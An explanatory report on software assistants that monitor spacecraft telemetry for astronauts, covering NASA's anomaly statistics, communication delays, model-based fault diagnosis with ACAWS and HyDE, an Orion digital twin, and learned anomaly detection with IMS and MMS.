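# AI assistants that monitor spacecraft for astronauts: design, trust and failure

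## Why would astronauts need an assistant that watches their spacecraft?

A monitoring assistant is software that watches a spacecraft's data, warns the crew when something looks wrong, and advises them on likely causes and what to do next. NASA and others have worked on such software for years, mostly for missions to the Moon and Mars, where astronauts cannot count on a quick answer from Earth. Crews have lived on the International Space Station (ISS) continuously since November 2000, largely without such an assistant, because engineers on the ground watch the station for them.

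*Supporting Crew Autonomy in Deep Space Exploration* (Wu and Vera, 2019) puts the space station's output at 400,000 signals from 350,000 sensors, including temperatures, pressures and valve positions. Engineers call this stream of measurements and status reports telemetry. Station crews typically have no access to the telemetry that the ground monitors, since nobody expects them to monitor it, according to *NASA's Identified Risk of Adverse Outcomes Due to Inadequate Human-Systems Integration Architecture* (Buckland, Parisi and colleagues, 2022).

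The crew gets alarms from the caution and warning system, the established onboard system that mostly compares measurements with fixed limits and alerts the crew when a value crosses one. It is quick and predictable, but poor at identifying what has broken, because a single failure can push many measurements past their limits at once. *Upgrading the Space Shuttle Caution and Warning System* (McCandless, McCann and Hilty, 2005) describes how the Shuttle display that summarised faults often filled up with extraneous messages that made diagnosis harder. Serious alarms are not rare. *When Earth Is A Pale Blue Dot*, a 2025 NASA presentation by Wu, counts 660 "Class 2" alarms on the ISS, about 29 a year, which require the crew or ground to act immediately to prevent injury, death or damage to the station.

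A life-support example illustrates most of the terms needed here. Suppose a valve sticks in the unit that removes carbon dioxide from the cabin air. The stuck valve is a fault, a defect or failure in a component. Carbon dioxide then rises faster than it should. This is an anomaly, which is behaviour that differs from what is expected, whether or not anything is broken. An unscheduled exercise session could cause a similar rise without any fault. Detection means noticing the rise. Diagnosis means finding its cause, in this case the valve and not a fan or a bad sensor. Prognosis means predicting what will follow and when, for instance that the air will become harmful in six hours. Those six hours are the time to effect, the time the crew has before the fault causes serious harm. Safing is a pre-approved automatic action that puts equipment into a safe condition. Here the software might shut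 the unit down.

Shutting down the carbon dioxide removal unit protects it, but carbon dioxide keeps rising, so somebody still has to find the fault. Panontin, Parisi and colleagues (2021) argue in *Human-Systems Integration Needs Analysis for On-board Anomaly Resolution During Earth Independent Operations* that, in deep space, putting a system into a safe state and waiting for help from the ground will sometimes not be enough, and sometimes not be possible. Wu and Vera describe a real performance anomaly in the station's carbon dioxide removal unit and a fault in a cooling valve. Mission control needed between two weeks and two months to resolve problems of this kind.

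### What mission control supplies

By Wu's figures, more than 85 specialists are available to the station's crew on a normal working day. They cover 22 console disciplines and have about 660 years of combined console experience. About 15 to 20 of them sit in the front room of mission control, each responsible for one system or task, such as power, life support or robotics. Back rooms and the Mission Evaluation Room support them. In the latter, engineers from NASA and from Boeing, the station's main contractor, work on hardware problems. Wu, Parisi and colleagues explain in *Toward Enabling Safe Earth-Independent Mission Operations* that the controllers keep track of one another through audio channels called voice loops, with each controller following more than a dozen at a time.

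Flight controllers' experience matters as well as their number. Lightning struck Apollo 12 twice within a minute of launch, and the alarms on board indicated a complete loss of electrical power, although the power system was working. One flight controller recognized the scrambled numbers on his screen from an old test in which a box that conditions sensor signals had lost power. Mission control told the crew to switch the box to its secondary power source, and the readings came back. Checking each reading against set limits would not have produced that answer, because it depended on the controller having seen the test.

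About four hours before Apollo 14's landing, controllers noticed that the lunar module's computer held an abort command nobody had given, which would have cut the descent short. Tapping the panel cleared it for a while, which suggested loose metal in the switch. Programmers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology wrote a procedure to make the computer ignore the command. In simulation, early versions crashed the lunar module several times before one worked. The ground team could work through these failures because it had simulators and people free to use them.

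In the slides that accompanied their paper, Buckland and colleagues credit a typical crew of four with 91 years of combined relevant work experience, compared with 660 for the specialists on the ground. The gap in expertise is wider than those totals suggest, because astronauts train across nearly all the systems and forget much of what they learn before they fly. A NASA training expert quoted in the slides explains that four people with 25 years each on four consoles cannot replace ten people with ten years each on ten consoles, although both groups have a hundred years in total. The crew also lacks the material the specialists work from. Wu and Vera found that, as of 2019, the station had no engineering data or safety information systems on board, and crews had no onboard help with problem-solving if the link to the ground failed.

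### What delay and blackout take away

Ground controllers can still help astronauts at the Moon with almost everything, but they may be too late to stop a slip. Apollo crews worked with a round-trip communication delay of about three seconds. *The Impact of Delayed Communication on NASA's Human-Systems Operations* (Parisi, McTigue and colleagues, 2024) gives an expected delay of 4 to 14 seconds for Artemis, NASA's current lunar programme. An earlier paper, *Effects of Communication Delay on Human Spaceflight Missions* (Parisi, Panontin and colleagues), attributes the increase to added delays in the network of antennas that carries the signal.

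A communication delay of a few seconds can matter in an emergency. After the oxygen tank explosion on Apollo 13, controllers believed that the last fuel cell had 18 minutes left. In that time the crew had to start up the lunar module and save the navigation data, which normally took around 20 minutes. Controllers cut steps from the procedure as they went and read the rest to the crew line by line, while the three astronauts confirmed, asked questions and reported pressures. Based on transcripts, Parisi and colleagues think that a delay of 5 to 14 seconds on each exchange could have broken this conversation down, though they did not measure the effect. Their 2024 review of the experimental literature coded 32 results from 22 papers. Only one result involved a delay in the lunar range, and it concerned air traffic controllers talking to the pilots of uncrewed aircraft.

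On a crewed trip to Mars, the one-way signal travel time to Earth would grow from nothing at departure to 22 minutes, according to *Communication Delays, Disruptions, and Blackouts for Crewed Mars Missions*, a NASA trajectory study. Wu and Vera give the same maximum. Other sources, including the 2024 review and The Planetary Society's *Challenges facing the human exploration of Mars*, give 24 minutes, but light needs only a little over 22 to cover the roughly 400 million kilometres between the planets at their farthest. Even with a 20-minute delay, if controllers take 15 minutes to work on a problem, their advice arrives nearly an hour after the readings it is based on. Controllers would also stop sending commands themselves, because they avoid "commanding in the blind", which means changing the state of a vehicle without knowing its present state.

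Communication also stops for about two weeks every 26 months, when the Sun passes between Earth and Mars. The NASA trajectory study gives a wider range for these blackouts, from several days to several months, depending on the radio band. *Lagrange-Based Options for Relay Satellites to Eliminate Earth-Mars Communications Outages* proposes relay satellites placed off to one side, which could route signals around the Sun. A crew that flies without them has to plan to manage without contact with Earth during a blackout.

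Parisi and colleagues sketch how work would move from the ground to the crew as the communication delay grows. At a round trip of 5 to 10 seconds, the ground starts to lose the ability to oversee the spacecraft live. At one to five minutes, the crew must make some urgent decisions alone, and at around ten minutes, the ground can no longer manage the vehicle from moment to moment. They call these thresholds notional, which is fair because no crewed mission has flown with a delay of more than about three seconds. Karasinski (2025), reviewing delay studies for NASA, lists a laboratory experiment in which teams took significantly longer to repair system failures under delay, mainly when they communicated by voice. But the same data suggested that teams without a delay may have been more prone to wrong repairs, so delay may not be entirely harmful.

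### How often it happens

Unexpected problems are common on crewed spacecraft. Wu, Parisi and colleagues found 362 anomalies in the mission reports of the 11 crewed Apollo flights. They classed 35 of these as significant incidents needing urgent diagnosis by an expert, or about three per mission on flights that lasted days. For the ISS, they counted 33 such incidents between 2002 and 2019. Buckland and colleagues report that ten of the 11 Apollo crews had at least one significant anomaly in which they relied heavily on mission control in real time.

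For these totals, an engineer marked an anomaly as significant if it affected a critical system such as power or life support, used up an essential resource such as air, or involved uncertainty, meaning that no set procedure existed, finding the cause took real investigation, and harm might follow soon. A well-understood failure in the power system would therefore qualify. The number of urgent anomalies whose cause was unknown at the outset must be somewhat lower than the totals, which do not list it separately. Wu, Parisi and colleagues also note that the vast majority of anomalies in flight already have an engineered response.

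NASA usually puts the station's rate at 1.7 incidents a year, a figure that Buckland and colleagues credit to a 2021 technical report by Panontin and colleagues. The conference abstract that Panontin and colleagues presented the same year gives no yearly rate, but it reports 67 high-priority entries in the station's log of problems under investigation, 35 of them malfunctions in vehicle systems. Later papers count 33 malfunctions, which suggests that someone reclassified two. Thirty-three incidents over the station's first nineteen crewed years is about 1.7 a year, though the rate was three to four a year when the station was new. The average excludes spacewalks, which Buckland and colleagues say would raise it greatly.

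At 1.7 a year, the chance of at least one such incident in any 30 days is about 13 per cent, which fits Buckland and colleagues' statement that the risk exceeds 10 per cent even on short missions. Wu and Vera put the chance of a high-priority problem in any 30 days of the station's early years above 60 per cent. That looks too high, even though they are counting the broader list of 67. Two-thirds of that list spread over about six years averages 0.6 a month, which gives roughly a 45 per cent chance of at least one problem in a month if problems arrive independently.

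A 30-month trip to Mars would involve about four urgent incidents at the station's lifetime average rate, or seven to ten at its early rate. These are rough estimates. A Mars ship would be much smaller than the ISS, with fewer parts to fail, but it would also be new, as the station was when its incident rate was higher. Wu and Vera expect similar rates because the subsystems will be similar, and even if the rate turns out to be lower, at least one urgent incident is likely.

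### Why NASA rates the risk as high

NASA's Human System Risk Board keeps a list of about 30 risks to crews and scores each for likelihood and consequence on five-point scales. One is that a crew with less help from the ground will respond inadequately to an unanticipated critical malfunction or make serious mistakes in a safety-critical procedure. In the 2022 ratings that Buckland and colleagues present, the likelihood of this risk is 5 for every type of mission, including flights to the ISS, but the consequence varies. It is 2 in low Earth orbit, where the board accepts the risk, 3 for missions to the lunar surface, 4 for a preparatory Mars mission and 5 for a Mars landing. The consequence is lower near Earth because the ground can diagnose the fault, send up a spare or bring the crew home. The risk is rated "red", or high, for lunar-surface and Mars missions because the same malfunction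 there could end in the loss of the mission or the crew.

NASA has since renamed the risk, and *Risk of Adverse Mission Outcomes Due to Earth Independent Human-Systems Operations*, a NASA page last updated in September 2025, describes it in much the same terms. Buckland and colleagues, who made the case for the risk's rating, list "Artificial Intelligence will address anomalies" among four erroneous assumptions about solutions. The other three are that better engineering, more training or a mission control that responds with a delay will be enough, and they want progress in all four areas.

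### One alert, from sensor to decision

On 11 December 2013 the coolant in one of the station's two cooling loops became too cold, and its pump shut itself down. This safing response worked as designed, but it left roughly half the station's equipment at risk of overheating, and around 30 alarms sounded. In mission control, one flight controller began restarting the pump while others worked out which systems to switch off and which to move to the other loop. Half an hour later the restarted loop was still too cold. Controllers had commanded a valve to send the coolant around the cooling circuit, but the valve had jammed. Ground teams worked on the problem around the clock for 12 days, and astronauts eventually went outside and replaced the pump module.

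Parisi, McTigue and colleagues (2022), in *Extreme Problem Solving II*, replayed this event for four astronauts on the way to Mars, at a distance where a radio signal takes 20 minutes to reach Earth. The crew would wait at least 40 minutes after the first alarm for a reply. By then, two of them should have restarted the pump, one reading the procedure and the other checking, while the other two decided what to power down.

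Just after the alarms sound, a monitoring assistant would trace the 30 messages back to one stopped pump, bring up the restart procedure, and estimate how long each piece of equipment can go without cooling. An ordinary alarm only reports that a value has crossed a limit.

The assistant would be more useful half an hour later. With the pump running again, a tired crew could easily assume the loop is healthy while it still circulates coolant cold enough to freeze a heat exchanger and cause an ammonia leak. A temperature can be within its fixed limits and still be wrong for the valve's intended position. Catching that requires comparing the reading with what the loop should be doing, which is the job of the diagnostic software at the core of most proposed assistants. The assistant would flag the mismatch and list the valve as a possible cause, along with anything else that could explain the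 cold reading, such as a faulty temperature sensor.

A monitoring assistant, as this report uses the term, only gives advice, whereas an autopilot would move the valve or stop the pump itself. How far beyond advice software should be allowed to go is a separate dispute. The crew still has to decide, before Earth can answer, whether to leave the pump off while the equipment heats up or run it and risk freezing the heat exchanger.

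## How does an assistant check live data against engineering models?

Engineers who design a cooling loop know how it should behave and roughly how its faults would appear in telemetry. They can put this knowledge into a computer model. In flight, software compares live readings with the model and identifies faults that could have produced those readings. This method, called model-based diagnosis, suits problems like the space station's jammed coolant valve in 2013.

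The Advanced Caution and Warning System (ACAWS), a prototype that NASA began developing around 2010, checks live data against engineering models. Its Fault Detector program turns telemetry into test results. TEAMS-RT, a commercial program from Qualtech Systems, uses those results to find the fault, and NASA's Fault Impacts Reasoner determines what else the fault has disabled. For some equipment, NASA has instead used the Hybrid Diagnosis Engine (HyDE), which predicts what the sensors should read and searches for a fault when the actual readings differ.

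### From readings to suspects

According to Frank (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, a TEAMS model lists a system's components, the ways each one can fail, and the connections that carry things such as current or data between them. It also contains tests, which are yes-or-no checks such as whether coolant flow is above a set minimum, and links each test to the faults it can detect. The software compiles the model into a table called a dependency matrix, with a row for every fault and a column for every test. Each entry shows whether that fault would make that test fail.

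The Fault Detector cleans raw telemetry before it reaches the matrix, as Frank and Aaseng describe in *Transitioning Autonomous Systems Technology Research to a Flight Software Environment*. The program discards physically improbable values, such as a temperature of 30 kelvin, and data that has not updated for an unusually long time. It then runs the tests on the remaining data and marks each one PASS, FAIL or UNKNOWN. Engineers can require several failures in a row, say three, before the program reports FAIL, so that a momentary glitch does not start a diagnosis. They can also suppress a test that would mislead. For example, if the crew switches a pump off on purpose, its flow test becomes UNKNOWN because zero flow no longer indicates a fault.

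The UNKNOWN result matters because TEAMS-RT not only marks as suspect every fault that could have caused a failed test, but also clears the faults that would have made a passed test fail. If a dead sensor's last healthy reading keeps appearing in the data, TEAMS-RT could therefore clear a broken component.

In 2011, NASA tested ACAWS in a mock-up space habitat in the Arizona desert. The habitat's software kept publishing a sensor's last known value after the sensor had failed. Spirkovska, Aaseng and colleagues (2013), in *Advanced Caution and Warning System, Final Report*, explain that they needed a flag showing whether a reading could be trusted, but the flag they got showed only whether it was recent. The habitat's clocks also drifted apart, so good data sometimes arrived late and looked out of date. In one day's log, a current sensor had a false failure rate of about 17 per cent.

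Some sensors reported every ten seconds and others only once a minute, so the full pattern of failed tests took up to 80 seconds to arrive after a complex fault. Until then, TEAMS-RT was working from a mixture of readings from before and after the fault.

### A cooling loop with three faults

Consider a simple cooling loop with one pump. Its model contains three faults and three tests:

| Fault | Flow test | Pump-current test | Fan test |
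|---|---|---|---|
| Dead pump | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Lost power feed | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Bad flow sensor | Fail | Pass | Pass |

A dead pump moves no coolant and draws no current. Losing the pump's power feed has the same effects and also stops a fan on that feed. A bad flow sensor reports low flow while the pump runs normally.

If we assume for now that only one thing is broken, its row must have "fail" for every test that failed and "pass" for every test that passed. An UNKNOWN result doesn't count for or against any row.

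Suppose the flow and current tests both fail and nobody has checked the fan. The assistant can rule out the flow sensor, because a bad sensor cannot explain the missing current. A fault in either the pump or the power feed could explain both failures, so these two form an ambiguity group, the set of possible faults that the assistant cannot tell apart with the available evidence. If the crew then finds the fan running, the assistant can rule out the feed, which leaves the pump as the possible fault.

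The habitat trial included a harder case of the same kind. When a 24-volt power supply failed, the telemetry looked the same as when the controller it powered failed, and much the same as when a separate 28-volt supply failed. Two manual checks could tell the three faults apart. An outside spotlight ran off the 28-volt supply, so if it came on, that supply was working. The 24-volt supply had an indicator light under the floor, and if that was lit, the controller had to be at fault.

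Qualtech's software can also choose the crew's next check, taking into account which component most urgently needs to be cleared, how costly the check is and whether the crew has the equipment for it. Spirkovska and colleagues got this feature only partly working in 2011 and wrote some of the recommendations by hand.

In other cases, further checks of the telemetry can't identify the fault. Frank and Aaseng worked with a power-distribution unit that sent all its data through a single processor, so the unit stopped sending data in the same way whether the processor failed or lost power. Their system also sampled electric current only once a second, probably too slowly to catch the spike from a short circuit, so a switch that tripped for no reason looked the same as one that tripped because of a short. These limits come from the sensors and wiring, and a better diagnostic program would not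 remove them.

### More than one fault

The rule used for the cooling loop assumes there is only one fault, which Qualtech calls "hugely optimistic" in a note that Spirkovska and colleagues reproduce. Whenever a test fails, the software has to declare healthy every component whose failure that test cannot detect. In the cooling loop, it declares the flow sensor healthy when the current test fails, even though both the sensor and the pump could be bad. A crew that replaced the pump would then see the flow test still failing and might conclude that the repair had not worked.

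Checking every combination of faults is not practical either. A model with 3,500 possible faults, about the size of an early ACAWS model of the Orion spacecraft, has roughly 6 million possible pairs of faults and 7 billion sets of three. TEAMS-RT has two ways to avoid this. Its standard diagnosis allows for any number of faults and treats a component as suspect if it might have contributed to the failed tests and no passed test has cleared it. Its minimal diagnosis looks for the smallest number of faults that would explain the results.

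In one habitat run with the failed 24-volt supply, the standard diagnosis correctly named the supply but could not rule out another 91 components, while the minimal diagnosis named only the supply. The long list was defensible because equipment that has lost power gives no evidence that it still works, but it would be little use to a crew in a hurry.

Minimal diagnosis had a different weakness: it kept no history of earlier results. Twice during the tests, the habitat's data dropped out for about a minute. Each time, the list of remaining suspects emptied and then refilled when the data came back, although the fault had not changed. Qualtech cautioned against relying too much on the minimal method, and Spirkovska and colleagues wanted the two methods properly compared before anyone chose between them.

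### A leak that is not in the model

Suppose the cooling loop springs a leak that lowers the flow and changes nothing else, and the engineers left leaks out of the model. The flow test fails, the current test passes and the fan runs. This pattern matches the row for a bad flow sensor, so the software reports a sensor fault. The crew might replace the sensor or ignore it while the coolant drains away.

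The crew would have no warning that this answer was wrong. An unmodelled fault is easier to notice when it matches no row. For example, if the current test failed while flow stayed normal, none of the three faults would fit, and the crew would at least learn that the model was missing something.

Adding the leak to the table would put it in an ambiguity group with the sensor, and one more test, such as the level in the coolant reservoir, could separate them. But leaks are hard to model even when engineers remember to include them. Frank and Aaseng point out that a coolant leak should lower the pressure gradually and may later raise temperatures. Temperatures may not rise if the surroundings are cold or the equipment is producing little heat. If the table lists a failed temperature test as a sign of a leak, a normal temperature would then cause the assistant to rule out a real leak.

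This is a serious limitation for crews far from Earth, because the matrix has no rows for the unanticipated malfunctions that NASA worries about. Partly for this reason, ACAWS also includes software that learns normal behaviour from past data and needs no list of faults.

### Consequences and predictions

The dependency matrix also doesn't show how a fault will affect the rest of the spacecraft. It links faults to tests, but a crew deciding what to do next needs to know which equipment depends on the failed part. *A system for fault management and fault consequences analysis*, by Colombano, Spirkovska and colleagues, distinguishes faulted components from impacted ones. A burned-out light bulb is faulted, while a bulb that is dark because of a power cut is only impacted and will work again when the power returns.

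To find impacted components, the software has to follow the connections outward from the fault. Colombano and colleagues built a module to do this for the habitat, but first had to add information to the TEAMS model. For components that behave unusually, they recorded whether a loss passes through to the components beyond. The module could also answer "what if" questions, so an operator could look up the effects of a failure before it happened.

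The Fault Impacts Reasoner does the same job for Orion. It also calculates losses of redundancy, which are easy to overlook because nothing has stopped working yet. A computer with two power feeds will keep running if one fails, but a second failure would shut it down. Frank singles out functions that one more failure would disable as a particular concern.

Impact lists can help even before the crew knows what has broken. When several faults are possible, the habitat module compares their impact lists and picks out the components that appear on all of them. In the cooling loop, equipment that needs coolant is at risk whether the pump or the power feed has failed, so the crew can start switching it off immediately. The fan would be affected only if the feed had failed, so the crew can deal with it later.

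HyDE is good at handling quantities that vary continuously. It accepts commands and numerical values directly, whereas TEAMS-RT works with discrete states, so somebody must first turn each measurement into a pass or a fail. HyDE's model gives each component a set of modes, such as "on", "off" and "stuck", and describes how quantities such as flow and temperature relate to each other in each mode.

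According to Frank and Aaseng, HyDE starts by assuming that nothing has gone wrong and predicts what the sensors should show. If a reading differs from the prediction, the program lists the hidden events that could have contributed, such as a valve sticking. It searches for an event or set of events that would account for all the differences. It then runs the model forward from each candidate and compares the results with new readings as they arrive.

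When the valve jammed in 2013, a HyDE model could have predicted the coolant temperature from the commanded valve position. The cold reading would have conflicted with that prediction, and a stuck valve would have been among the possible explanations. TEAMS-RT could have reached the same answer only if an engineer had already written a test comparing the reading with the expected temperature. The Fault Detector allows tests of any complexity, so the two programs differ partly in whether engineers put the physics in the model or in the tests.

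Frank says HyDE is more powerful than TEAMS-RT but needs more computation, and NASA has used it on fairly small systems. On the space station, it monitored a water-quality analyser using a model of 70 faults and 22 data items. Frank and Aaseng also ran it on recordings of real malfunctions in a unit that recovers hydrogen from methane, and it diagnosed them correctly. Real malfunctions are better evidence than staged ones, but there were only a few, and the engineers probably knew what the recordings contained when they built the model.

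### The ACAWS model of Orion

NASA's model of Orion is much larger. According to Frank, the version that the ACAWS team tested included about 3,500 failure modes, from faulty sensors to the loss of major components, and about 2,500 telemetry items. It produced a new diagnosis every second on a Linux laptop. By 2019 the model had grown to 5,000 faults, compared with 159 in the same project's model for a simulated habitat.

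The team ran ACAWS on data from Exploration Flight Test 1, an uncrewed Orion flight in 2014, from before launch until after landing. To create the faults, the team combined normal Orion data with fault signatures it had developed with support from NASA's flight operations staff. This is good evidence that the software can keep up with a whole spacecraft's telemetry, but weaker evidence that its diagnoses would be right in flight. The same project produced both the model and the faults, so a mistaken belief about how Orion fails could have affected both. Flight controllers who evaluated ACAWS expected it to help them, given enough training.

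A laptop is also powerful compared with most spacecraft computers. Frank and Aaseng rewrote the diagnostic programs in languages normally used for flight software, and moved several to a type of processor and operating system suitable for flight. The programs worked there on small test systems. At the time of that paper, they had not yet measured how much computing power a full spacecraft model would need.

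### The Orion power-system digital twin

The information needed for a model of this size is usually scattered, and someone has to assemble it. The engineers who modelled the habitat worked from its schematics. Spacecraft designers now often use SysML (Systems Modeling Language), a standard notation for recording a system's parts, connections, behaviour and requirements in a form software can read.

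Between 2020 and 2022, NASA used SysML to build a digital twin of the electrical power system on the Orion spacecraft for Artemis I, an uncrewed flight around the Moon. A digital twin is a model of a particular spacecraft or subsystem, updated with its actual configuration and live data. Hill and Nicoli (2026), in *Human-Centric Digital Engineering*, describe how this twin connected the SysML model to the system's requirements, the design as flown, and live telemetry.

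The SysML model shows the layout, such as which battery feeds which unit, and the requirements specify what each unit should do. The as-flown record lists the hardware actually on board, since technicians sometimes install something other than what the original drawings show. Telemetry adds the present state. An engineer who notices a low voltage could, in principle, trace the reading to the unit it came from, then look up the voltage that unit should have and the hardware that was installed.

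Hill and Nicoli consider the twin quite successful, and say that SysML worked well because the twin had a limited and well-defined scope. Hill co-wrote an earlier paper on the twin, so their assessment is not independent. They say the twin can take in live telemetry but do not report that it detected or diagnosed a fault. To do that, it would need something like the fault modes and tests in a TEAMS model, or the failure modes in HyDE.

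Hill and Nicoli's paper is mainly about NASA's engineers and doesn't propose ways to support crews. Its second half describes uses for new tools in engineering work. In one, software assembles the material for design reviews as a project proceeds, so reviewers spend less effort looking for information. Under the heading "AI suggests, Humans Decide", Hill and Nicoli propose assistants that check designs for errors, help write documents and search past projects for relevant lessons. In their worked example, optimization software designed a metal bracket weighing 0.021 pounds. A version adapted for machining weighed 0.030 pounds but resisted vibration better.

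Writing about digital twins in general, Hill and Nicoli say that some twins linked to working equipment can already run "what if" scenarios faster than real time and predict failures or maintenance needs. They suggest combining twins with augmented or virtual reality for remote inspection, maintenance and training. Astronauts could plausibly use all of these, but Hill and Nicoli do not discuss that.

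Two of Hill and Nicoli's recommendations would still suit a monitoring assistant. They want AI tools to show how uncertain each suggestion is and the reasons for it, with links to the original data. They also want organizations to plan for people disagreeing with the software, by training them to override it and feed corrections back into it. However, a crew with a failing cooling loop may not have time to check the software's work the way an engineer choosing a bracket can.

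So far, NASA has run ACAWS on Orion data on the ground, used HyDE on the station for one piece of equipment, and built a digital twin of one Orion subsystem. An onboard twin of a whole spacecraft that diagnoses faults for its crew is still only an idea in this literature, though Wang and Delgado's *The Role of AI in JSC Engineering* lists "digital assistants for fault diagnosis" among the applications of AI at NASA's Johnson Space Center.

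### When the spacecraft changes and the model does not

All of these programs assume that the model matches the spacecraft. Frank warns that the software is only as good as the knowledge in it, which initially comes from measuring the hardware before flight.

Suppose the crew moves the cooling loop's fan to a different power feed during a repair, and nobody updates the model. Months later, the original feed fails. The flow and current tests fail, but the fan keeps running. Because the model still shows the fan on the original feed, the software rules out that feed and diagnoses a pump fault. The same reasoning gave the right answer earlier, but this time it leads the crew to replace a healthy pump.

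A software update could cause a false alarm. If new control software runs the pump more slowly to save power, flow and current may both drop below their old limits, and the assistant would report a dead pump. As a pump gradually wears, it might move less coolant while drawing a normal current. The assistant would then wrongly report a faulty flow sensor, because the model includes a dead pump but not a worn one.

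These examples are invented, but the habitat team faced real mismatches. It had inherited a model from the previous year's desert trial and updated it by adding 82 sensors, renaming components, and revising the paths along which faults could spread. Even then, the habitat kept changing. Someone accidentally left an interface unit out of the habitat's software, which cut off a humidity sensor. After a few days of troubleshooting, the engineers connected the sensor through a different unit. ACAWS did not run with a complete and correct version of the habitat's software until it was in the desert.

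Routine repairs create similar work. The habitat's procedure for replacing a wireless sensor unit allows a crew to fit an equivalent from another manufacturer. The crew must then update the tables that match each sensor to its channel and calibration. Spirkovska and colleagues had not yet written the details of this step. If someone plugs a sensor into the wrong socket, ACAWS should list it as bad, just as it would a failed sensor.

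Planned changes are easier to handle. Colombano and colleagues explain that a TEAMS model can contain switches for different operating modes, such as drawing power from a primary or a backup source. Setting a switch changes the paths the software follows. An improvised repair has no switch, so an engineer has to edit the model, recompile the matrix, and rerun known faults to check that the model still diagnoses them correctly.

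Using separate models for diagnosis and impact analysis multiplies the work. Colombano and colleagues expected such models to become inconsistent, so they built their impact module on the existing TEAMS model. Keeping one shared model still takes discipline. Hill and Nicoli stress that anyone using a model needs to know whether it is the latest approved version or a working draft. On a spacecraft, the crew would also have to report every change they make, including temporary ones.

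Engineers on Earth could do most of this editing. An update to the model can usually wait for a message to travel back and forth, but it could not wait out a communications blackout of two weeks or more. A cautious stopgap would be to set any test affected by the repair to UNKNOWN until someone corrects the model. In the cooling loop, this would mean ignoring the fan after the crew had moved it. If the feed then failed, both the pump and the feed would be suspects, and the crew would know to check the feed before replacing the pump.

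## How does it learn what is normal from tests and past flights?

Some monitoring software learns from recorded telemetry how equipment behaves when it is working, then flags readings that differ from that record. Because it does not need a list of faults, it can reveal problems that nobody foresaw. But it usually cannot identify what has broken, and it flags anything new, even if it is harmless.

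### Two normal states

Suppose the pump in the cooling loop has two speeds. At low speed it draws 2 amperes and its motor stays at 20 °C. At high speed it draws 4 amperes and the motor stays at 30 °C. A conventional alarm might allow anything from 1.5 to 4.5 amperes and from 15 to 35 °C. A reading of 2 amperes at 30 °C passes both checks, although it matches neither speed. The motor is 10 °C hotter than it should be at that current, perhaps because the coolant no longer carries its heat away.

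To measure how unusual this is, the software has to put amperes and degrees on a common scale. Suppose 1 ampere and 5 °C each count as one unit. The reading has the right current for low speed but is 10 °C too hot, so it lies 2 units from the low-speed state. It has the right temperature for high speed, but its current is 2 amperes too low, so it also lies 2 units from the high-speed state. If training readings normally lie within 0.5 units of one state or the other, the software flags this one. A reading off by 0.3 amperes and 2 °C (0.4 units) would lie 0.5 units away, the square root of 0.3² + 0.4².

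The result depends heavily on the scales. One ampere and 5 °C are a natural choice because they are the standard deviations of the two measurements if the pump spends half its time at each speed. If an engineer had counted 20 °C as one unit, the hot motor would be only 0.5 units from the low-speed state, and the software would accept it.

### The Inductive Monitoring System

NASA's Inductive Monitoring System (IMS) applies this idea to many measurements at once. It treats all the readings from one moment as a single point in a space with one dimension per measurement (Iverson, Martin and colleagues, 2012, *General Purpose Data-Driven System Monitoring for Space Operations*). Engineers can add calculated values, such as how fast a pressure is changing or the gap between a valve's commanded and actual positions, and can give a critical measurement more weight.

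IMS groups the training data into clusters, one point at a time, and stores each cluster as a box with a lowest and highest value for every measurement. If a new point lies close enough to the centre of the nearest box, IMS stretches that box to include it. Otherwise it starts a new box. In flight, it reports the distance from each new reading to the nearest box, which is zero if the reading is inside a box.

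For the pump, IMS might learn one box from 1.7 to 2.3 amperes and 18 to 22 °C, and another from 3.7 to 4.3 amperes and 28 to 32 °C. The suspicious reading is 8 °C (1.6 units) above the first box and 1.7 amperes (1.7 units) below the second. IMS would report the smaller distance, 1.6.

It also reports how much each measurement contributed, and here it would attribute the whole deviation to temperature. But the second box is almost as close, and measured from that box, the problem would appear to be low current. An engineer can use the contributions to decide where to start looking, but they don't establish the cause.

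An engineer also has to decide how far from a box's centre a point can lie and still join it. Larger boxes need less memory, but the pump's two states are only 2.8 units apart. With a maximum distance of 3, IMS would merge them into one box covering 2 to 4 amperes and 20 to 30 °C. The suspicious reading would then fall inside the box, and the software would be no better than a pair of fixed limits.

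IMS first went into service in the space station's mission control, where it monitored the four large gyroscopes that turn the station without using propellant. Some had worn out and needed replacing, so flight controllers wanted early signs of trouble. Iverson and colleagues chose 13 values per gyroscope, four of them calculated, and trained IMS on seven to ten months of data recorded once a second, or roughly 18 to 26 million sets of values per gyroscope. They built a separate model for each gyroscope because their characteristics differed.

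A more general version, the Anomaly Monitoring Inductive Software System, followed for the station's external cooling loops and learned from a year of data. Some of its models covered a single part of a loop, such as the pump module, while others covered a whole loop to catch problems that appear only in how the parts interact. NASA later certified this version for mission control, along with 15 other applications for the controllers who handle cooling and the station's orientation. All of these ran on consoles on the ground, so trials with astronauts would be needed to show whether such warnings help a crew.

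### How improbable is that distance?

A healthy pump can briefly give the same reading as the faulty one, 2 amperes at 30 °C. When the crew switches the healthy pump from high speed to low, the current drops immediately but the motor takes a few minutes to cool.

Including the rate of temperature change, or some earlier readings, in each point works better than adding more training data alone. A motor at 30 °C and cooling then looks different from one stuck at 30 °C. If the training data only gains more recordings of speed changes, IMS will learn boxes for the cooling motor too, and a motor that stays hot because of a fault will match one of them.

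NASA's Meta Monitoring System (MMS) instead examines the distances themselves. According to Tech Briefs (2022), a magazine that publicises NASA inventions, many detection systems produce only a deviation score and leave an expert to interpret it, which can lead to false alarms. IMS distances are not standardised and depend on features of each model, according to another Tech Briefs article. A distance of 2, for example, might be alarming for a pump but routine for a battery.

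According to NASA's *Meta Monitoring System (MMS)*, the program learns two probability distributions, one of scores from normal data and one of scores from anomalous data. It then calculates how probable the latest scores are under each. Suppose that 1 in 100 normal pump readings scores about 2, mostly during speed changes, and that 1 in 5 readings does during known faults. A score of 2 is then 20 times as probable under the anomalous distribution. If the pump is just cooling down, its scores soon fall and the distribution for normal data fits better again. If the scores stay high, the problem is probably not temporary.

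The odds of a fault also depend on how rare faults are, so they are not necessarily 20 to 1. The anomalous distribution is only as reliable as the fault data used to build it. NASA describes the program as making "limited use" of anomalous data, and a new kind of fault could produce scores unlike those of any earlier one.

Someone still has to choose the score that triggers a warning. Iverson and colleagues describe a common rule of thumb, which is to score normal data that was not used for training and set the alert level to at least twice the standard deviation of those scores. This needs no examples of faults, but the right level can vary drastically between data sets, and the rule gives no estimate of how many real faults it would miss.

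The alternative is to try every possible threshold on data that includes known faults, and plot the share of faults detected against the share of normal readings that set off an alarm. An engineer can then use the plot to pick a threshold with an acceptable balance between the two, and to help choose the number of boxes. But this method requires a good number of labelled faults, which few systems have had.

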